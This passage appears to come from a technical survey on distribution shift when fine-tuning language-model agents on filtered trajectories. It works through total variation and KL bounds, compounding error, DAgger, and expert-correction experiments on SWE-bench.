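Let $P_0$ be the distribution of all the trajectories that the behavior policy produces, and $P^{+}$ the distribution of those that pass the success filter. With a success rate of $\rho$, the distance between them is exactly

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{+}, P_0) = 1 - \rho.$$

Filtering changes the probability of a successful trajectory from $P_0(\tau)$ to $P_0(\tau)/\rho$, which is at least as large, and reduces the probability of a failed trajectory to 0. The two distributions therefore differ most on the set of failed trajectories. This set has probability $1 - \rho$ under $P_0$ and 0 after filtering, so the total variation distance is $1 - \rho$.

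In the five-call task, where each call fails with probability 0.1 and the agent repairs a failure with probability $r$, the distance is 0.226 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.376 for $r = 0.1$. In the experiment by Li, Shi and colleagues on rebuilding scientific software, at most 1,422 of 9,000 attempts passed, so the distance is at least about 0.84.

An imperfect check changes the result only a little. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a paper on automated success monitoring, gives the general formula. If the filter accepts $\tau$ with probability $\alpha(\tau)$, the kept trajectories have density $P_0(\tau)\,\alpha(\tau)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. If the tests in the five-call task let through one failed attempt in ten, then for $r = 0.5$ the TV falls from 0.226 to 0.198, and 2.8 percent of the kept attempts are failures.

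With $1 - \rho$ in it, the bound limits the loss on the old policy's trajectories, so it does not measure how much filtering harms the trained model. The trained model follows a different policy and would never produce many of the trajectories that the filter removed. In the example, the filter removed the attempts in which the agent gave up after a failed call. A model that has learned to repair every failure will not produce such attempts, so their absence from the training data does no harm.

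The new model doesn't produce the kept distribution either, because it cannot reproduce the good luck in the kept attempts. The relevant distance is between $P^{+}$ and the distribution of trajectories from running the success-conditioned policy $\pi_{+}$ in the real environment.

### The five calls again

Since $\pi_{+}$ and the kept attempts both repair every failure, a trajectory is fully described by which of the five calls failed. The two distributions differ only in how often calls fail, which is 10 percent of the time in use and 5.3 percent ($r = 0.5$) or 1.1 percent ($r = 0.1$) in the kept data.

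A failure-free trajectory is more common in the kept data than in use, and every other trajectory is more common in use. The total variation distance is therefore the difference between the probabilities of a failure-free trajectory in the kept data and in use. This is $0.763 - 0.590 = 0.173$ for $r = 0.5$ and $0.946 - 0.590 = 0.356$ for $r = 0.1$.

Suppose a model makes every call correctly but gives up as soon as one fails. Let its loss on a trajectory be 1 if it makes any mistake and 0 otherwise. Its average loss is then the share of trajectories that contain a failed call.

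| Loss of the model that gives up | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| On the kept trajectories | 0.237 | 0.054 |
| In use, with 10% of calls failing | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| Increase (equal to the TV) | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| In use, with 30% of calls failing | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Increase (equal to the TV) | 0.595 | 0.778 |

When 10 percent of calls fail, the loss rises by exactly the TV distance, so no smaller bound can hold for every model. The case of $r = 0.1$ is more worrying. The model handles 95 percent of held-out successful trajectories without a mistake, but in use it completes only 59 percent of its tasks, compared with 62 percent for the agent that generated the data.

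These figures are for trajectories that $\pi_{+}$ produces, whereas in use the model produces its own. This difference does not affect this loss, because the model has done what $\pi_{+}$ would have done up to its first mistake, so the chance of a first mistake is the same on both sets of trajectories. A loss that counts every mistake can differ between the two sets, because earlier mistakes change the histories in which later ones occur.

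The unfiltered attempts are further from use than the kept ones. Their distance from the trajectories of $\pi_{+}$ is again $1 - \rho$, or 0.226 for $r = 0.5$, compared with 0.173 after filtering. The filter brings the training data closer to use by this measure, even though it makes failed calls too rare, because TV on whole trajectories counts wrong actions as well as missing situations. Here the filter removes all the wrong actions, which reduces the distance by more than the lost failures increase it. A developer who wants to know only whether the training data contains enough failures has to compare the inputs separately.

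### A service that fails more often

The last two rows of the table show what happens if the service becomes less reliable after training and 30 percent of calls fail. For $r = 0.5$, the TV between training and use rises to 0.595, and the model that gives up now fails 83 percent of the time.

This distance has two parts. The TV between the kept trajectories and those of $\pi_{+}$ in the old environment is 0.173, and the TV between $\pi_{+}$'s trajectories in the old and new environments is 0.422. By the triangle inequality, the total is at most the sum of the two, and here it equals the sum. So 0.17 of the increase in loss comes from the filter and 0.42 from the changed service. For $r = 0.1$, the filter's part is 0.36 and the service's part is unchanged.

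*Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses only the second part, to bound how much more often an imitator that may stop when unsure will do so after the environment changes. The probability of any fixed event along the expert's trajectories can change by at most the TV between those trajectories in the two environments. The paper extends this to the imitator by following both policies only up to their first disagreement, as in the argument about the first mistake above. In the five-call task, an imitator that stops at every failed call would stop in 41 percent of attempts before the change and 83 percent after it, an increase that again reaches the bound of 0.42.

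### When the limit becomes empty

For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more is uninformative, and the bound soon reaches 1 as tasks get longer. With fifty calls instead of five and the original failure rate of 10 percent, the TV between kept trajectories and use is 0.48 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.87 for $r = 0.1$. For $r = 0.5$, the model that gives up has a loss of 0.933 on the kept trajectories and 0.995 in use, an increase of only 0.06, while the bound allows a loss of 1.41.

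A single unfamiliar element in every test history immediately raises the TV to exactly 1. For example, Lv and colleagues replaced the names of the tools with random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. The tool descriptions are part of every history, so no test history could have occurred in training. The TV is also 1 when they renamed a keyword in the format of the tool calls, though their agents handled that change well. It is 1 again when they kept a tool's familiar name but edited its description to forbid its use, which reduced the accuracy of an agent trained by SFT by about 50 points. TV measures whether the inputs are new, not whether the novelty matters for the right action.

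The same difficulty arises if a developer treats the training set itself, a finite list of texts, as the training distribution. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which bounds how well a model performs on altered versions of its inputs, notes that the TV between a finite pool and a continuous test distribution can be 1. A small TV is therefore an assumption about coverage that the bound does not establish. For agents, the set of possible texts is finite but so large that almost every long test history will be absent from the training set.

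Estimating the TV between the underlying distributions is no easier. A classifier trained to distinguish kept trajectories from those from deployment gives a lower bound on the TV. If it is right 90 percent of the time on an even mix, the TV is at least 0.8. But low accuracy doesn't show that the TV is small, which a guarantee would require, because a better classifier might still tell the two apart.

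Lauffer and colleagues use a practical substitute for total variation distance to compare the histories of a student and an expert. They convert each history into a vector with an embedding model, fit a normal distribution to each set of vectors, and compute the Fréchet distance between the two distributions, which depends only on their means and covariances. The distance is much larger between student and expert than between random subsets of the expert's own trajectories, a baseline for which it stays very low. This is good evidence that the histories differ, but no inequality bounds the agent's loss using the Fréchet distance, and two different distributions can have the same mean and covariance.

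A large TV does not imply harm. A model that always repairs has a loss of 0 both on the kept trajectories and in use, although the TV between them is the same 0.173 or 0.356 as for the model that gives up. The bound allows for the worst model compatible with the distance. Real models are seldom that bad, because they generalise from the errors they have seen and from what they learned before fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to determine whether they generalise well enough.

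### Losses without a maximum

The log-loss that SFT minimises has no maximum. It grows without limit as the probability the model gives the right action approaches 0, so no finite $B$ exists for the bound.

A developer can cap the loss by mixing a uniform distribution over tokens into the model's output. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a 1 percent share for the uniform distribution, the loss is at most 16.5 on one token and 826 on an action of 50 tokens. A TV of 0.17 would then allow the loss to rise by about 140, compared with a loss of 0.81 for the whole phone-number lookup in the earlier example.

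*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), on adapting models to corrupted inputs at test time, proves an alternative that needs no maximum. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from training to test,

$$\kappa = \sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

For a loss $L$ and any $\eta > 0$ for which the exponential average on the right is finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L] + \frac{\kappa + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[e^{\eta(L - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L])}\big]}{\eta}.$$

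The second term in the numerator is small if the loss varies little across the training data. So the developer needs to know that very large losses are rare in training, but doesn't need to rule them out.

In the five-call task, suppose a model is certain of every action except the repair, to which it gives a probability of 0.01. Each failed call then adds 4.61 to its log-loss. For $r = 0.5$, a kept trajectory contains 0.26 failed calls on average and a trajectory in use contains 0.5, so the average loss is 1.21 in training and 2.30 in use. This model's loss is at most 23, which it reaches with five failures, so the TV bound applies and limits the average loss in use to 5.2. The KL bound, with $\kappa = 0.09$ and the best choice of $\eta$ (about 0.15), gives 2.30, exactly the average loss in use. The KL bound is exact when the test distribution is the training distribution reweighted by $e^{\eta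 L}$, which is true here because the loss depends only on the number of failures and use differs from training only in how often failures occur.

The KL divergence $\kappa$ is also easier to calculate than the TV, since it adds up over the steps of a trajectory. Pinsker's inequality, which *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* applies to its own bound, then gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$. For $r = 0.5$ this upper bound is 0.21, and the true value is 0.173. But $\kappa$ is infinite if any trajectory that can occur in use cannot occur in the kept data, so an entirely new tool makes this bound uninformative too.

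### Density ratios and Russo's proposition

The TV bound *adds* a fixed amount to the training loss, so even a model with no loss on the kept trajectories could have a loss of 0.173 in use. This is too pessimistic for the five-call task. For any $r > 0$, every trajectory that occurs in use also occurs in the kept data, though perhaps rarely, so a model with zero loss on all of them has zero loss in use. A bound that *multiplies* the training loss is also zero in this case. If no example is more than $M$ times as common in use as in training, the loss in use is at most $M$ times the training loss.

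$M$ is sensitive to very rare examples because it is the largest ratio. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) therefore uses a coefficient based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio. The paper uses this coefficient to bound the error of a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) on answers unlike those it was trained on. The coefficient is defined only if everything that can occur in deployment can also occur in training.

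Russo gives a bound of this kind for success-filtered data (Proposition 6.1). Let $\hat\pi$ be the fitted model and $\Delta$ the amount by which its log-loss on successful trajectories exceeds that of $\pi_{+}$. Then the success rates of the two policies satisfy

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_{+})| \le \sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The recorded actions follow $\pi_{+}$, so $\Delta$ is the sum, over histories $h$, of $d^{+}(h)$ (visits to $h$ per successful attempt) times the KL divergence between $\pi_{+}$ and $\hat\pi$ at $h$.
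2. Replacing $d^{+}(h)$ by $d_{\pi_{+}}(h)$, the average number of visits when $\pi_{+}$ itself runs, increases this sum by a factor of at most $M$. The new sum is the KL divergence between the complete trajectories of $\pi_{+}$ and $\hat\pi$.
3. Pinsker's inequality turns that divergence into a TV of at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Success is an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than the TV.

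The second step requires

$$M = \sup_h \frac{d_{\pi_{+}}(h)}{d^{+}(h)},$$

visits in deployment over visits in successful attempts. The main text of Russo's paper prints this ratio upside down, with successful attempts on top, whereas the proof in its appendix uses the direction given here. The coverage ratio in Li, Wu and colleagues' theorem also has the target policy on top and the data below.

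The five-call task confirms that the printed version cannot be right. Let $r = 0.1$, and let the fitted model repair half of all failures. A kept trajectory contains 0.055 failed calls on average, and each adds $\ln 2$ to the loss, so $\Delta = 0.038$. The policy $\pi_{+}$ always succeeds, while the model succeeds 77 percent of the time, a difference of 0.23. The printed ratio never exceeds 1.60 in this task, which would limit the difference to 0.17, below its actual value. With the ratio inverted, $M$ is 9.1 and the limit is 0.42, which is above the actual difference.

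The value of 9.1 assumes that the model reacts only to the current call and whether it has just failed. A failed call is 9.1 times as common in use as in the kept data, and no other situation is more common in use than in the kept data. If the model may react to the complete history, the ratio must account for five failures in a row, which are $9.1^5$, or about 62,000, times as common in use, and the bound is too large to be useful. A language model does receive the complete history, so using 9.1 depends on an assumption about how the model generalises.

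When such an assumption is reasonable, the proposition shows how closely the model has to fit the data. To keep the success rate within 0.1 of $\pi_{+}$'s, $\Delta$ must be at most 0.011 for $r = 0.5$, where $M$ is 1.9, and at most 0.0022 for $r = 0.1$. The model therefore has to fit the data more closely when they come from an agent that rarely repairs its errors, and such data contain fewer repairs to learn from. The same proof covers a changed environment if the numerator of $M$ counts visits in that environment. With 30 percent of calls failing, $M$ rises to 5.7 for $r = 0.5$ and 27 for $r = 0.1$. However, the comparison is then with $\pi_{+}$ in the new environment, where $\pi_{+}$ may itself do badly, as in the case where only the backup service works.

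Russo notes that $M = 1$ for a single task in a deterministic environment, so the shift adds no penalty when a model that fits the successful trajectories well is put to use. Across a mixture of such tasks, $M$ is the overall success rate divided by the success rate on the hardest task. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half, $M$ is 5 even though every tool behaves predictably. If some tasks have no recorded success, the kept data give no upper limit on $M$.

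## How mismatch grows when a student imitates an expert

A student's mistakes lead it to histories that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. For example, if the expert always opens the right file in a debugging task, a student that opens the wrong one has no demonstration of what to do next. Researchers call this compounding error. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, but more has to go wrong for this to happen than researchers long assumed.

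### The quadratic bound

The worst case comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $T$ be the horizon, the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy, $\pi_E$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the student. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps at which the student departs from the expert, averaged over the histories that the expert visits. Then

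$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To see why, we can follow the student until its first mistake. Until then it has acted as the expert would, so its histories occur as often as the expert's. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that mistake, the student may incur the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Summing over all steps gives a bound of $T(\varepsilon_1 + \ldots + \varepsilon_T) = T \cdot T\varepsilon$.

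*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the bound is tight. A student reaches it if it makes all its mistakes on the first step and can't undo any of them. An average error rate of $\varepsilon$ then means a first-step error rate of $T\varepsilon$, and each of those errors brings a penalty of $T$.

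They also cite a milder example, due to Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each symbol of a sequence from the previous one. Their formula applies to a model that has to continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and picks the wrong symbol 1 percent of the time. When it is given the correct previous symbol, it makes an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 symbols. In use, its input is its own previous symbol, so after one mistake every later symbol is wrong until a second mistake corrects it. The expected number of wrong symbols is then 9.4 in a sequence of 50 and 28.7, about three times as many, in a sequence of 100.

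Most language-model agents receive a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt, so the total loss is at most 1 however long the attempt lasts. The same argument then shows that the student's failure rate can exceed the expert's by at most $T\varepsilon$. For a student with an error rate of 1 percent over 50 steps, that is 50 percentage points. This limit grows only linearly in $T$, but errors on that scale can still make an agent unreliable on long tasks.

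### Asking the expert about the student's histories

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to move the training data toward the histories that the student actually reaches. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the recordings.
2. The student performs the task itself.
3. For every history that the student reached, the expert supplies the action it would take there. These actions serve only as labels, and nobody has to execute them.
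4. The new labels join the earlier data, the student retrains on all of it, and the next round begins at step 2.

In the debugging example, the new data would include the history with the wrong file open, along with the expert's advice to close it and look elsewhere. After the last round, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation, whichever round it came from.

The benefit depends on how much a single mistake costs when the expert takes over right afterwards. Call the largest such cost $u$, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the student's error rate on its own histories. Then

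$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon'.$$

In the proof, the expert first controls the whole task, and the student then takes over one more step at a time. Each of the $T$ handovers raises the cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the student departs from the expert at that step. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with $T$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic.

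For an agent with a pass-or-fail outcome, $u$ is the drop in the expert's chance of success after one wrong action. If the expert can still succeed in nine out of ten such attempts, $u$ is 0.1, and the limit in the 50-step example falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the wrong action is a command that deletes the only copy of a file, $u$ is 1, and labels for the histories that follow don't help.

That calculation assumes an error rate of 1 percent on the student's own histories, which DAgger has to achieve. Its guarantee relies on a result about no-regret methods in online learning, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. DAgger measures each round's student on that student's own histories, so if the average loss is low, at least one student must have a low loss on its own histories. After on the order of $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors,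 the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy on the histories from all $N$ rounds. If the student is too small to imitate the expert in messy situations, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high even with more rounds.

Early students can make so many mistakes that their histories are irrelevant to later students. DAgger therefore lets the expert control a fraction $\beta_i$ of the steps in round $i$. The theory requires the average of these fractions to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, the simplest schedule, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

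### When ordinary imitation avoids the penalty

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound looked like a reason to prefer DAgger to learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is smaller than it seemed. They analyse a student that minimises the log-loss, as SFT does, on $n$ recorded expert trajectories. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the student's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

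$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear. The older analysis gives a bound about $T$ times as large. As an illustration, take a pass-or-fail task, a million candidate policies and 1,422 trajectories, the number that Li, Shi and colleagues kept. With 95 percent confidence, the student's success rate is then within 0.10 of the expert's, whether the task has 5 steps or 500. (A real language model can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the number itself means little for agents.)

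The quadratic bound is still correct. The older analysis combined it with a bound of about $\ln|\Pi|/n$ on the error rate per step, which $n$ trajectories guarantee. Both bounds are tight, but not in the same problem. The error rate per step is that high only if a student that errs at all in a trajectory errs throughout it, and such a trajectory loses $R$ only once, however many mistakes it contains. If a bad trajectory instead contains one decisive mistake, it may still lose $R$, but the error rate per step is lower by a factor of $T$.

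Foster and colleagues therefore count bad trajectories instead of bad steps:

1. Let $q$ be the chance that student and expert disagree at least once along an expert trajectory. Trajectories without a disagreement earn the same reward, so the student loses at most $Rq$.
2. The value of $q$ is the same along the student's own trajectories, because the two policies behave identically until they first disagree. The argument can thus switch from the expert's histories to the student's without a penalty.
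3. Minimising the log-loss amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories. Standard results limit the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and the expert's distributions, $\sum_\tau (\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{P'(\tau)})^2$, to $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a deterministic expert this distance is at least $q/4$, which limits $q$.

The theorem requires the number of candidate policies to stay fixed as the task gets longer. This is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every step. The other conditions fit language-model agents less well. One candidate policy must match the expert exactly, but a student is usually a smaller model that can't reproduce everything its expert does. A version of the theorem for imperfect candidates also doesn't contain $T$ explicitly, but it measures the misfit by a chi-squared divergence over whole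 trajectories, which can grow with $T$. If the best candidate has a divergence of 0.01 at each step, independently of the others, the total is 0.64 over 50 steps and 1.7 over 100.

The expert must also be deterministic, but developers usually sample an expert's actions at random. When the expert is stochastic, the bound on the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, though in a pass-or-fail task it still doesn't grow with the horizon. If rewards accumulate at every step, the number of trajectories needed can again grow as $T^2$. A matching lower bound shows that online methods such as DAgger cannot avoid this in general.

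In the experiments accompanying the theorem, students with the same architecture as their experts learned to control a walking figure and to play an Atari game. Lengthening the tasks from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably widen the gap between student and expert, and in the game the gap narrowed. In a third task, a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. The gap grew with length in this task, and so did the size of the expert's weights, which Foster and colleagues use as a proxy for the policy's complexity. Long agent tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since an agent has more to keep track of in a longer debugging session.

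DAgger can still have a large advantage when the expert is hard to copy. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but any bad first action is easy to repair at the second step. A student that learns from recordings of the expert has to learn the rule, so the number of trajectories it needs grows with the rule's complexity. A student trained with DAgger can learn the repair instead, and needs only a few trajectories. Foster and colleagues call the construction "somewhat contrived", but a small model that cannot copy how a large model searches a codebase may be in a similar position. It could still learn how to continue from its own clumsier search.

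The theorem assumes that the recordings show the expert in the environment where the student will be used. If the tools fail at random, keeping only successful recordings violates this assumption. The density ratio $M$ from Russo's bound would then apply even to a student that meets all the other conditions.

### How far the histories drift apart

Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift in two software agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had both trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They drew ten tasks at random and collected 50 attempts from each model. They then computed the Fréchet distance between the embedded histories of student and expert separately for each turn, averaging over pairs of groups of ten vectors. The vectors came from a Qwen3 embedding model and had 4,096 numbers each. If the fitted normal distributions have means $m_1, m_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,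 \Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The KL divergence between the fitted distributions followed a similar course. Training the students to imitate this expert had therefore not removed the gap.

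Compounding error predicts a rising distance, but the rise could have other causes. Each history includes all the earlier turns, so one early divergence would separate all the later histories even if the student made no further mistakes. The mix of attempts also changes as quick ones end, and those still running at turn 40 may be mostly ones in which an agent is stuck. Ten vectors are also very few for estimating a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, though the low distances between subsets of the expert's own attempts suggest that the small sample alone does not produce the pattern. Testing whether the drift harms the agent requires training on the student's histories and measuring the result.

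### On-policy expert corrections

Plain DAgger is awkward for language-model agents. The expert supplies one action at each history, and the student's next action may go in another direction, so no outcome shows whether the advice was any good. Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish the attempt instead. They call the resulting data on-policy expert corrections:

1. Draw a switching turn at random between 0 and 30.
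2. Let the student work on the task until that turn. If it submits a solution earlier, discard the attempt.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the system prompt and the earlier tool calls, and let the expert continue. The expert receives no hint that another model took the first steps.
4. Run the unit tests on the final code and keep the trajectory only if all of them pass.
5. Remove trajectories that contain long loops, with the repetition filter described earlier.
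6. Fine-tune the student on the expert's actions. The student's actions remain in the input, but the training code masks them out of the loss.

This produces recovery trajectories in which the student makes mistakes and the expert then repairs them. Because the repairs work, these trajectories pass the success filter with the mistakes still in them. Synthetic disturbances, covered in a later section, can also produce such trajectories.

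In the larger experiment, the student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The comparison group trained on complete expert trajectories, with the same unit-test and repetition filters. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Data added to the 32B student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
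| 2,000 expert trajectories | 34.4% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| Corrections, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| Corrections, without masking the student's actions | 31.8% |

Replacing some expert trajectories with corrections, while keeping the amount of data roughly equal, raised the score by 4.6 points in the smaller comparison and 4.0 in the larger one. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Neither difference would be conclusive by itself, but the two are similar. A mixture also worked better than either kind of data alone, perhaps because the corrections contain fewer examples of how to begin a task well.

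The comparison with other published agents is less clear. The best model scored 40.0 percent. SWE-smith-LM-32B, an earlier agent built on the same family of models, scored 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but 40.2 percent in its developers' own evaluation.

A 7-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter expert also gained more from corrections than from complete expert trajectories. In ablations on SWE-bench Lite, a different set of issues, corrections raised the student's score from 13.3 to 17 percent. The score was also 17 percent without masking, but without the repetition filter it was 11 percent, below the starting score. The best 7B model resolved 20.8 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

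If compounding error is the cause, a later switch should help more, because it provides histories that are further from the expert's. Lauffer and colleagues trained three students on 372 corrections each, plus the same number of expert trajectories. The students scored 31.0 percent with switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent with switches at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent with switches at turns 16 to 30. Scores rose with later switches, as expected, but the highest and lowest differed by only eight tasks.

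Corrections did not appear to stop the student from looping. GPT-5 sorted the unresolved attempts by cause. Among attempts that ended without a submission, loops accounted for 50.0 percent for the model trained on 3,000 expert trajectories and 53.7 percent for the best model trained with corrections. The two models failed to submit about equally often.

### When a student's own successes make it worse

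In the row without masking, the only change was that the student also learned from its own part of the trajectories. This erased nearly the whole gain, even though all the trajectories had passed the unit tests. Lauffer and colleagues found the same thing when the student produced the complete trajectory. They ran the 32B student on its training tasks three times, and it solved 36 percent of them. They then applied both filters and trained the student on the remaining trajectories. Its score on SWE-bench Verified dropped severely. The 7B student gained little or nothing from the same procedure.

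Russo's theorem guarantees that exact success conditioning never does worse than the policy that produced the data. Here, training the student on its own successes made it worse, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must not have held.

The loops suggest which ones. Some training tasks are so easy that the student solves them even after reading the same file over and over. In those cases the loop hardly affects the chance of success, so exact success conditioning would leave the loop's probability almost unchanged. SFT on a finite dataset can raise it, because a loop adds a long run of nearly identical actions to the loss. These all push the weights in the same direction, and training passed over the data three times. A model that loops more may still solve easy tasks but run out of turns on hard ones. The theorem also covers only the environment that produced the data, and the test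 tasks came from a different collection than the training tasks.

The repetition filter had already removed the most obvious loops before the 32B student trained on its own successes, so loops may be only part of the explanation. Even exact conditioning on success might have improved the student only slightly. If most of its individual choices barely affect whether it succeeds, the success-conditioned policy is close to the original one, and small fitting errors can outweigh the improvement. Testing the retrained student on its training tasks would help separate these explanations. A decline there would suggest poor fitting, while a decline only on SWE-bench Verified would suggest that the change of tasks was the cause.

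The harm is not universal. In the test that *daVinci-Agency* reports, GLM-4.6 improved slightly after training on its own filtered trajectories.

### DAgger for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. Before each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the expert acts. In either case, the expert supplies an action for that history, and the student trains on it. The expert acts with probability 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. In a second version, which resembles the corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, the student acts for up to 40 turns and the expert then completes the attempt. Unlike in those corrections, the expert also labels the student's turns.

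The students were Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, with 512 attempts in each of the five rounds. The experiment included three other methods:

- SFT used 684 expert trajectories whose code passed the tests.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.
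- On-policy distillation lets the student act alone and trains it to give its own tokens probabilities closer to the expert's.

The table shows the share of issues resolved on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other 34 could not run in the test environment.

| Method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful expert trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
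| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, expert completes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with a draw at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger with a draw at each turn did best at both model sizes. It also solved the most tasks in a held-out set of 100 from SWE-Gym, but only one more than the next-best methods at 4B and two more at 8B. The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that run used a subset of only 293 tasks.

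Imitating the expert through SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained student. SFT raised the 4B student's submission rate from 52 to 98 percent of attempts and doubled the number of issues it resolved. DAgger left the submission rate unchanged but raised the share of issues resolved by another 4.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 attributed 20.3 percent of the failed submissions to syntax and runtime errors after SFT, and 15.9 percent after DAgger.

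Li, Qiang and colleagues measured shift by letting the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks and computing the average KL divergence of its token probabilities from the expert's on the histories the student visited. This measure is closer than the Fréchet distance to the error rate in the DAgger theorem, because it captures how differently the student and expert would act in the student's histories, not just how those histories differ from the expert's. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10.

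Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the rise in divergence to covariate shift. Overfitting could also explain it, because SFT made repeated passes over a small fixed set of trajectories while DAgger kept collecting new ones. Measuring the divergence on fresh expert histories would distinguish the two. If it rose there too, the student would be getting worse at imitation in general, whereas a rise only on the student's own histories would mean that covariate shift was the cause.

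The training schedule also departs from the theory because the expert's share never falls below 0.6. Its average therefore doesn't go to zero, and the original guarantee doesn't apply. At that share, the student gets five turns in a row only 1 percent of the time, so the training data contain many isolated student mistakes but almost none of the long detours in which an unaided student gets lost. The version in which the student controls the opening does contain these detours, but it scored about 2.5 points lower. This may mean that correcting mistakes early matters more than showing the student how to escape from a long failed search, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

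The two studies support different conclusions about the success filter. Lauffer and colleagues applied the unit-test filter to every kind of training data, so the gain of 4 to 5 points from corrections comes from the histories in which the expert's actions begin, though the tasks that survive the filter also differ somewhat. Li, Qiang and colleagues required passing tests only for SFT. For DAgger and on-policy distillation, they kept every attempt that ended in a valid submission, right or wrong. DAgger's lead over SFT (4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 at 8B) therefore combines the effects of the student's histories, a looser filter and a different supply of data. DAgger and on-policy distillation used the same filter, so filtering doesn't explain DAgger's lead of 3.9 and 3.6 points there, but the two methods also differ in their loss.

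Both studies' results are evidence that the gap between student and expert lowers scores on software tasks by several points. Neither study trained a student on the expert's unfiltered trajectories, so neither measured the filter's own effect.

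## Tests that change tools, feedback and tasks after training

Lv and colleagues changed the tools, the tools' outputs or the questions after training, whereas the software agents in the experiments with expert corrections and DAgger kept the same tools. They compared an agent trained by SFT with one trained by reinforcement learning. The SFT agent often ignored new tool descriptions and error messages, even when these contained exact instructions. Reinforcement learning prevented many of these failures, but neither agent did well when a tool returned nothing or when the tools worked in the opposite direction.

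### The OpenAgent experiment

Lv and colleagues call this problem setting OpenAgent. Their tests use the simulated twelve-tool map service from the phone-number example. Both agents began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and learned from 6,050 training questions. The 880 test questions concern places that don't appear in the training data. The questions need between one and six tool calls, and nearly 40 percent need three or more.

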